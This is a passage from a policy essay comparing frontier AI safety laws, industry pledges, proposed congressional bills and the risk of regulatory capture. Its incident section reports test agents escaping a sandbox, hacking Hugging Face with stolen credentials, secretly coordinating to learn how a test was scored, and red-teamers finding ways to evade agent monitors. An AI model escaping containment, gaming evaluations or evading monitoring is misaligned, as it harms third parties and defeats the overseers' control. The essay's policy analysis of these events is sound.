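| **Outside check** | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used one | Same as California | Compulsory every year | Expected, with exceptions |
| **Incident report** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or be badly hurt | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergency | Same as California | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes | Not in this law | Yes | Yes, mainly through a separate EU law |
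| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Governor signed it in July 2026 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

SB 53 also applies to models that a company uses only internally. According to the law firm ZwillGen, large developers must send assessments of the catastrophic risks from such use to California's Office of Emergency Services. This matters because a company may use a model for months before the public hears of it. The same office, which normally deals with earthquakes and wildfires, receives the incident reports. It must also let the public report incidents, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*.

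European law requires companies to test their most capable models, reduce the risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The details are in a Code of Practice that companies can choose to sign. Signatories should normally have outsiders evaluate a model, but they can skip this if it resembles one already considered safe or if they can't find a qualified evaluator.

Illinois has the strictest of the three state laws because it requires independent audits (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Auditors must report any breach they find and can be penalized if they neglect their duties. CSIS worries that this could discourage the small research groups that now do much of the testing.

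The state fines are tiny for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU maximum would be $600 million.

### Promises that companies write themselves

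SB 53 doesn't require companies to meet any particular level of safety. A California Assembly analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for what companies disclose. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI laws, points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could admit to doing "essentially nothing" about a risk and still comply. A company can also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new plan without it. ARI doubts that the state would notice anything but flagrant violations, because nobody outside the company has to check.

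The law does require companies to give a reason when they make an important change to a plan, so they can't quietly drop a promise. It also bars them from making seriously misleading statements about catastrophic risks. But this second rule gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep plans vague, because a company that makes fewer promises is less likely to break one.

Illinois's audits would help with enforcement, but an auditor who finds that a company has kept a weak promise can't make it adopt a stronger one.

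Legislators considered tougher rules and dropped them. Earlier versions of New York's RAISE Act would have required outside audits, protected whistleblowers and stopped companies from releasing high-risk models. None of these provisions survived, though New York's general whistleblower law still covers many workers. California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. CSIS concludes that the bills that passed were modest and mirrored what the industry already did. This helps explain why they impose little burden, but it also means they require little new from careful companies.

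The American Enterprise Institute calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) similarly argues that SB 53 can ease a problem much like the Collingridge dilemma by producing evidence for later laws.

The public has seen little of that evidence so far. California won't start publishing anonymised summaries of incident reports until 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The summaries must leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. Officials may already have learned a lot from the confidential reports, but outsiders can't yet tell.

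### The break-in at Hugging Face

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI lost control of some of its agents. The company was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The agents got out, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

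The facts emerged in stages over almost four months.

| Who reported it | What people learned | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 21 | Its agents had escaped and broken into Hugging Face | The company's announcement |
| Hugging Face | The agents had reached five customer datasets, apparently while looking for answers to the test | The victim's investigation |
| METR, August | About 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another, and about 700 joined the attack | An outside investigation |
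| OpenAI, August 26 | The models had also compromised parts of its own research systems | The company's report |
| California's attorney general, November 16 | OpenAI had allegedly admitted to more than 80 cases of losing control of agents in tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 | A state investigation that included a subpoena |

The most important findings came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This is more worrying than ordinary cheating by one model, because safeguards designed to contain a single agent may not work against hundreds that cooperate.

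### Did any legal duty make a difference?

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the July attack. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that state laws generally define a reportable incident as one that causes actual harm, such as death or injury, or one in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. Nobody was hurt in the attack. The agents did evade OpenAI's controls, but California counts deception only if it clearly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Whether a hacking test qualifies as such a test is open to argument. According to Anthropic's McCandlish, the law's computing threshold also excluded the attack.

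The other laws were no more useful. New York's had not taken effect, and WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed that state's law only on July 6. The European code fits the incident better, because it calls for companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if nobody is injured. But the EU rules mainly cover models on the European market, and the models in this incident were experimental. The European Commission also could not fine developers until August 2, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement.

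No public evidence shows that a legal duty specific to AI brought the attack to light. OpenAI may have sent California a confidential report, but most of what the public knew by the end of August came from a nonprofit with no legal powers, the victim and OpenAI itself. The safety plan that OpenAI had to publish didn't stop the agents from getting out.

If the state had required OpenAI to report each loss of control when it happened, officials might have seen a pattern before July. That depends on how many of the 80 or more incidents happened before then, and on whether the Office of Emergency Services had people who could recognise the pattern. A simple correction would be to require reports of near misses as well as incidents that hurt someone.

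### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two laws that are not specific to AI (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public-nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

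OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. The company says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The state wants a judge to order changes at the company, take any profits from the alleged violations and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted one violation for each undisclosed incident, the penalties would come to about $265,000. Courts can instead count each misleading statement, or each customer it reached, as a violation, which could make the total far higher.

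People who oppose new rules can fairly cite this case. An old consumer law let the state demand records, which apparently gave a much fuller count of incidents than OpenAI had published. But the state acted only after a spectacular failure. The judge would also have to decide which safeguards are adequate without a standard from the legislature, and might not rule for years.

The case also shows a weakness of voluntary disclosure. OpenAI published 27 incidents, and the state is now using the gap between that number and 80 against the company. Another company might decide it's safer to publish nothing. If every developer had to report incidents, companies would no longer be at a disadvantage for being honest about them.

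Published plans may still be useful in court. Anyone claiming that a company misled people needs a public statement to compare with what the company did, and laws like SB 53 require companies to publish such statements.

### Promises to the White House

The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary agreements. In June 2026, after the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, President Trump signed an order that lets companies give officials early access to new models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has testing agreements with five developers. The government has also used compulsory powers, invoking export controls on June 12 to stop non-US citizens from using Mythos or Fable, a related Anthropic model.

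In September, leaders of AI companies signed the White House Accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, so Microsoft and Amazon are missing. The accord contained four commitments but no dates. In December the companies agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

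- **By December 31, 2026,** each company will form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a schedule for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027,** each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will try to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The pledges remain voluntary, and the timetable has no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the first deadline just by signing a contract on December 31. But the companies agreed to hire auditors within about four weeks, and legislatures rarely act that quickly.

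A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord. It formally began work in October and has until about mid-February to decide how the government should handle the technology. It is also building a system for companies to report hacks and other problems early. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". But they didn't discuss any new laws or rules at their October meeting, so they would have to use existing powers or public pressure against a company that ignored them.

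In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups welcomed the voluntary steps but argued that they go only as far as the companies allow. The groups want the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now see much more of a company's work than an auditor who reads its safety plan. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees nearly the same access as its own staff, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

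OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The evaluators may see just as much, but a bank can't send its examiners away, and the examiners work for an agency that can order the bank to change. An outside evaluator such as METR can only publish what it finds and hope that the company, its customers or the government will act.

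Publication can still be valuable. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to watch its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid detection. They also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning when they started. OpenAI now monitors all such training for its most capable models. It might have done this anyway after July, but a reader of its safety plan probably wouldn't have discovered the gap.

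### What the laws cost, and whether they change behaviour

CSIS compares nine sets of rules but doesn't estimate what any of them costs to follow. Without measured costs, the belief that these laws are cheap is based on how few companies they cover and how closely they copy existing practice. The libertarian Reason Foundation usually opposes regulation, so its praise of SB 53 for leaving room to experiment is some evidence that the burden is light.

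In a hypothetical example, a company that needed ten people at $400,000 each to comply would spend $4 million a year. That would be 0.8% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the level at which most of California's duties begin, and 0.02% for one with $20 billion. Annual audits would add to this, especially if each state required a different one.

There is also little evidence on whether a published plan makes a company behave differently. CSIS cites several groups that grade AI companies on safety:

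- The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that only three of seven companies reported serious testing for dangers such as bioterrorism.
- SaferAI gave the best company's risk management a score of 34%.
- A project that tracks an earlier set of voluntary promises, made in Seoul in 2024, gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading companies a C or worse.

These grades show that voluntary plans left a lot undone, but they don't measure the effect of the new laws. The 2025 results came before SB 53 took effect. The graders also had to rely heavily on what companies chose to disclose. A better test would compare the same companies before and after the law, using records that an outsider had checked. Even then, with so few frontier developers, one accident or one new chief executive could hide the law's effect.

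Individual cases don't show whether light oversight has made a difference. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, it did what the Seoul promises called for, but its managers might have done the same without them. After the July attack, OpenAI isolated its tests better, restricted internet access and added monitoring. A frightening but luckily small accident prompted those changes, as Wildavsky would expect.

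### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
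| **Main sponsor** | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Who tests models** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **When the government can block a model** | When it finds the model dangerous | Before any release, by refusing approval | When it finds the model unacceptably dangerous |
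| **What is binding** | Evaluation, but no federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, and possibly limits on the pace of development |
| **Place on the ladder** | Outside audit, with a power to stop the work | Licensing | Inspection, with a power to set caps |

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Republican Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, announced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill has changed a good deal since then. The original had Republican sponsors and would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to FAI, a think tank. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws alone, but Obernolte, who led the original with Trahan, hasn't formally joined it. The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three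 proposals with a Republican backer, Maloy.

The MONITOR Act has the strictest rule for releasing a model, but approval before release wouldn't have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models. The SAFE AI Act fits that kind of danger better because its evaluators would examine models before a company used them internally. They might have noticed that the test environment wasn't secure, or they might have missed it, as OpenAI's own staff did. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others, so a victim like Hugging Face would have a clearer claim for its losses.

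The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight. These powers would go well beyond modest oversight. They could in practice amount to a ban on fully automated AI research, and they would let CAISI legally enforce the pacing that Amodei and others have called for.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately. Eighteen months before December 2026, California hadn't yet passed SB 53, and the release of Mythos Preview was ten months away. A regulator needs some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards. But during the delay, it could halt a model without having inspectors to determine whether the model was dangerous. Congress could have the evaluators' work and the reporting duties start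 earlier, since neither requires a complete set of safety standards.

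## Can the overseers be trusted, and will their powers stay small?

The bills before Congress would let federal officials block AI models, and one bill would also let them limit how fast models improve. Some people would object to these powers even if the officials could recognise every danger and write a rule to fit it. They expect the industry to take control of its regulator, point out that governments themselves built the deadliest weapons, and doubt that any power stays small for long.

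### Why an industry might want a regulator

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation, and that "as a rule" it mainly benefits them. This is the classic account of regulatory capture, although Stigler didn't use the term.

Stigler treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and businesses want. A government can pay an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices. Subsidies attract newcomers who want a share, so he thought an industry would usually prefer limits on entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress created in 1938, had not let any new major airline start by the time he wrote.

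Voters tolerate this because each loses little. Suppose a rule earns ten companies an extra $100 million each and costs 330 million people about $3 each. The companies will hire lobbyists to defend the rule, but hardly anyone will spend an afternoon fighting it to save $3.

Stigler tested his theory on trucking. By the early 1930s railways were losing business to trucks, and every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits were stricter where railway journeys were short, because that is where trucks competed best.

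Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, suggest a more innocent explanation for the national pattern. States with long railway journeys may have had fewer people, so heavy trucks endangered fewer of them. The two also think Stigler exaggerated the power of business. Within a few years of his article, the federal government had begun deregulating airlines and trucking and had adopted many environmental rules that industry opposed, so capture is a common danger but not inevitable.

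A rule can also help large companies without anyone intending it to. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the views of the economist Sam Peltzman, who developed a less absolute version of the theory. Peltzman accepts that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. Regulators require drug trials, which established companies can afford much more easily than small innovators can, and many small banks closed after the financial reforms of 2010 raised their costs.

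### How Japan's nuclear regulator failed

Safety regulators can lose their independence in less obvious ways. In 2012, an independent inquiry set up by Japan's parliament blamed the Fukushima accident on "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", the company that ran the plant.

Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. Staff moved between regulating and promoting, retired officials often went to work for electricity companies, and the regulator relied on those companies for expertise. The inquiry into the Fukushima accident found that both the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami as high as the site could cut off all power to the plant, but the regulator didn't make TEPCO fix the problem.

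Japan replaced this regulator in 2012 with one outside the ministry, and restricted its staff from returning to jobs that promote nuclear power. In 2024 the new authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because of a possible active fault beneath it, the first such refusal under the stricter rules. This is some evidence that reform can work, though it took a disaster to prompt it. The new system has been slow. By the end of 2024, only 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident had restarted.

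The United States had separated the two roles much earlier, in 1975, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The three AI bills would partly recreate the conflict between those roles by putting the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. Congress could reduce the conflict by giving the regulator its own budget and a head whom the commerce secretary can't dismiss.

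AI regulators would also depend heavily on the companies for knowledge. Dickinson thinks regulatory capture is especially likely in this industry because the technology changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and those firms know far more than officials do. Lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies, and this can tilt the rules in the companies' favour even if nobody is corrupt.

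### Is Amodei's plan regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He argues that its "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" would not work for the many small custom models businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He would reportedly rather discipline AI companies through product liability than an approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

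Sacks is right about fixed costs, since compliance costs of $4 million a year would take 80% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 million. Exempting small developers, as Anthropic recommends, would spare such companies, but safety advocates also worry about small models that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. Lawmakers probably cannot protect small developers and also cover all the danger.

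Politics doesn't always favour large firms, either. Stigler noticed that small firms often have more influence over politicians than over markets. When the government limited oil imports in 1959, it let the smallest refineries import 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest only 3.8%.

Some of Amodei's critics worry about the industry's own role in regulation rather than about start-ups. The columnist Timothy Carney argues that big business doesn't need to capture rules it created (Carney, 2026, *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A limit that slowed every company equally would tend to protect whichever was ahead.

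Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that large technology firms have often kept rivals out by exploiting existing rules rather than seeking new ones. It also says that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies may press an AI regulator to protect them from competition. These points make a plot against start-ups less likely, but a rule proposed with good motives can still be unfair.

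### The bill that Anthropic drafted

A leaked bill gives better evidence of what a company asks for in private. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found it weaker than the original FRONTIER Act in several ways:

- Outside evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no official standards to meet.
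- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, users and the public, but the draft didn't mention the harm from leaving it available.
- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model on the grounds of catastrophic risk.

Like the original FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state laws on frontier AI. It would also never let the department set standards for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. Hashim did think the draft had good provisions on security and on models that escape containment. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, argued that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a dangerous model. If he is right, a captured law could be worse than having no law.

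Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that congressional staff had wanted to see the company's ideas written as a bill (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He said the draft didn't include everything the company wanted, and Anthropic promised to revise the part that overrides state laws. His explanation is believable, and it describes the dependence on industry that worries Dickinson.

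The draft fits the findings of *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of capture for which Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Most worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that emphasise the wrong goals. Fifteen of the 17 mentioned companies' power to decide which questions policymakers discuss. Seventeen interviews can't measure how often capture happens, but they suggest that the kind Sacks worries about is less likely than the kind most of these experts feared.

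### When the government is the danger

Regulators are meant to protect the public from private companies and individuals, but governments made every nuclear weapon that exists. They also ran the largest germ-weapon programmes, and the biggest of these violated a treaty.

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Three years later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. Its members promise never to develop, make or stockpile such weapons. Unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

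The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to make civilian medicines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Foreign governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths.

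Members of the convention later spent six years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors wouldn't catch cheats and might expose commercial and defence secrets. The first objection was reasonable, because a laboratory can destroy its bacteria before a visit and grow more from a single vial. But the largest programme in history had continued for nearly two decades under a treaty without inspectors.

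### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist there, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but couldn't prove it.

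If the FBI was right, the attacker worked for the government, had permission to handle anthrax, and was helping to develop a vaccine against it. Congress responded with the Select Agent Program's registration rules and FBI checks. The government also paid for many more laboratories to study such pathogens, which gave more people access to them.

### Can civilian rules reach military work?

Domestic rules can cover government laboratories, as the Select Agent Program's do. In 2019 the CDC made the Fort Detrick laboratory stop working with listed agents for several months, partly because it wasn't reliably decontaminating its waste water. But oversight had missed a serious problem at another Army site, Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, which had been sending out live anthrax in samples that should have been dead. Investigators discovered that this had gone on for about a decade, after a private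 laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in one of the samples in 2015.

Other rules leave out much of what governments do. The NRC licenses power reactors but not the plants that make nuclear weapons. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. California's SB 53 excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

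Civilian rules can therefore reduce accidents and thefts at government sites, if legislators apply them there, but they can't stop a government that has secretly decided to build a weapon. Only other countries, legislators with access to secrets, or insiders like Pasechnik have much chance of exposing such a programme, so protecting whistleblowers is more useful here than requiring licences.

Oversight can even add to this danger when companies have to tell the government about their discoveries. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before it warned the company. Hackers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in 2017, and other attackers then used it in that year's NotPetya cyberattack. If companies had to report new software flaws or weaknesses in encryption, the government would hold more such secrets. A law could reduce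 the risk by sending the reports to a civilian agency and requiring officials to fix each flaw unless a senior official outside the spy agencies approves exploiting it.

Government wrongdoing doesn't excuse private carelessness, so none of this is an argument against inspecting companies. But the more a law concentrates dangerous technology in government hands, the more the public has to trust the government. Reporting and audits cause little of this concentration, while a ban on private work that exempts the military would cause a lot.

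### Do small powers grow?

Borders argues that a powerful state rarely stays within its limits. Checks and balances work for a while, but when they fail, the people in charge take more power. Officials also have good reason to ask for more authority, because the public blames an agency for the disasters it allowed but seldom notices the inventions it delayed.

American drug regulation grew step by step from a labelling rule into a licensing system.

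| Year | What happened | What the law then required |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Public anger over adulterated food and fake remedies | Honest labels |
| 1938 | A medicine containing a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people | Evidence of safety; the company could sell the drug after 60 days unless officials objected |
| 1962 | Thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad | Official approval before sale, with evidence that the drug works |

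American drug law took 56 years to grow from rules on labels in 1906 to licensing in 1962. Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 change had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though critics replied that the decline had begun earlier. The thalidomide case is the most worrying for anyone who hopes that powers will stay small, because Congress tightened the 1938 law even though an American official had already used it to keep the drug off the market. But few people today would want to return to the rules of 1906, so some of this growth was a sensible response to experience.

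The rules on recombinant DNA that followed the Asilomar meeting, by contrast, became less strict. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing its guidelines within three years, after experiments suggested that the danger was small. By the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed special review.

The guidelines were easier to relax than a drug law because they were not a statute. Members of Congress had proposed several bills to write them into law, but none passed. The institutes could therefore change the rules themselves, on the advice of a committee that followed the research. No new industry depended on keeping the rules, and many scientists wanted them loosened. No disaster had prompted the guidelines, while each new drug law followed deaths or injuries.

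Proposals to regulate AI have so far both shrunk and grown. The federal reporting proposal disappeared with a change of president, and California and New York dropped their stricter provisions before passing their laws. But after OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, members of Congress proposed powers that would have seemed extreme a year earlier. If drug regulation is a guide, a serious accident would expand regulators' powers far more than any clause in today's laws would.

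### Expiry dates

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It mainly guards against growth in the overseers' powers. Dickinson and Frazier like it because supporters then have to show that a rule works, rather than opponents having to show that it doesn't. They think it would also limit capture, because a rule that mostly protects large companies would have to survive another vote.

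Experience with sunset clauses is mixed. After the September 11 attacks, Congress let investigators obtain business records for terrorism cases under a section of the Patriot Act that was due to expire in 2005. Congress renewed the section several times. From 2006, the NSA secretly used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress ended the mass collection in 2015, two years after a leak revealed it, when the section was about to expire again. The deadline helped force the reform, but only once the public knew about the collection.

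Sunset clauses can also remove rules that nearly everybody wants to keep. In July 2023, the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme that protected dangerous chemical plants against terrorists. One senator blocked a quick vote, the programme lapsed, and federal inspectors lost the power to check security at about 3,200 high-risk sites.

Lawmakers will find it hard to judge whether to renew a rule meant to prevent rare disasters. Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a rule halves that chance. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is about 95% without the rule and 97.5% with it, so lawmakers would learn almost nothing from such a period about whether the rule works. They would have to look at near misses and at what inspectors had found. It may be wiser to put expiry dates on the strongest powers, such as blocking models,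 and to make reporting duties permanent, because lawmakers need the reports to decide whether to renew the other powers.

### Delayed starts and compulsory reviews

Dickinson and Frazier also propose "sunrise" clauses, which postpone a rule until the agency can enforce it competently. For example, companies wouldn't have to send in detailed safety documents until officials could evaluate them. This makes capture less likely, because a regulator with its own experts depends less on the industry for expertise.

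There is little evidence that sunrise clauses work, and delay can be dangerous. In 2008 Congress ordered railways to install automatic braking on many lines by the end of 2015. The railways weren't ready, so Congress gave them at least three more years. In December 2017 a speeding train derailed near DuPont, Washington, and killed three people. Investigators found that the braking system would have prevented the crash. The industry was unprepared, not the regulator, but the public still bore the risk. Opponents could also keep a rule from ever starting by refusing to fund the agency's staff, so a sunrise clause needs a date by which the rule must take effect.

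A compulsory review is gentler than an expiry date because the rule stays in force while officials study whether it is still needed. Dickinson and Frazier want the law to name the reviewer, the measures of success and the findings that would trigger a change, since a vague review can become "bureaucratic pageantry". The two-yearly review of the Select Agent Program's list took more than four years to get *Brucella* removed. Reviews of the DNA guidelines worked faster because the committee that studied the evidence could get the rules changed.

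### Independent evaluators

Outside evaluators address capture most directly, because they give officials a source of information other than the company. But evaluators can be captured too, especially if the company chooses and pays them.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired their own auditors to measure pollution, and the auditors often reported that a dirty plant met the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy on about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The new system assigned each factory an auditor at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit, and the factories polluted less.

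Anthropic's draft bill would have done nearly the opposite. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have much better access than most auditors, but they are there because the companies invited them.

Lawmakers could copy the central fund and the rechecking. Random assignment would be harder to copy, because there are few AI developers and few organisations able to evaluate them. Deciding whether a model is dangerous is also much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, so the improvement might be smaller.

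### Courts

Courts protect companies and the public against officials who exceed their powers. Judges have narrowed the American law against hacking and ruled against restrictions on publishing encryption software. Since 2024, federal judges have not had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

Courts are less useful against a captured regulator, which usually does harm by doing nothing. The Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule. So the public can rarely challenge a regulator's failure to order a company to stop its work, although the company could challenge such an order. A law could correct this by letting states or injured people sue when the regulator ignores a clear duty.

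The other difficulty is speed. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to win in court before it could block a model, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. That would strongly protect against political abuse, but a model could spread long before the judge ruled. Federal judges can already issue emergency orders that normally last no more than 14 days. Congress could give the regulator a similar power to halt a model for two weeks. To extend the halt, the regulator would have to convince a judge, who would weigh the harm of blocking the model against the harm of allowing it.
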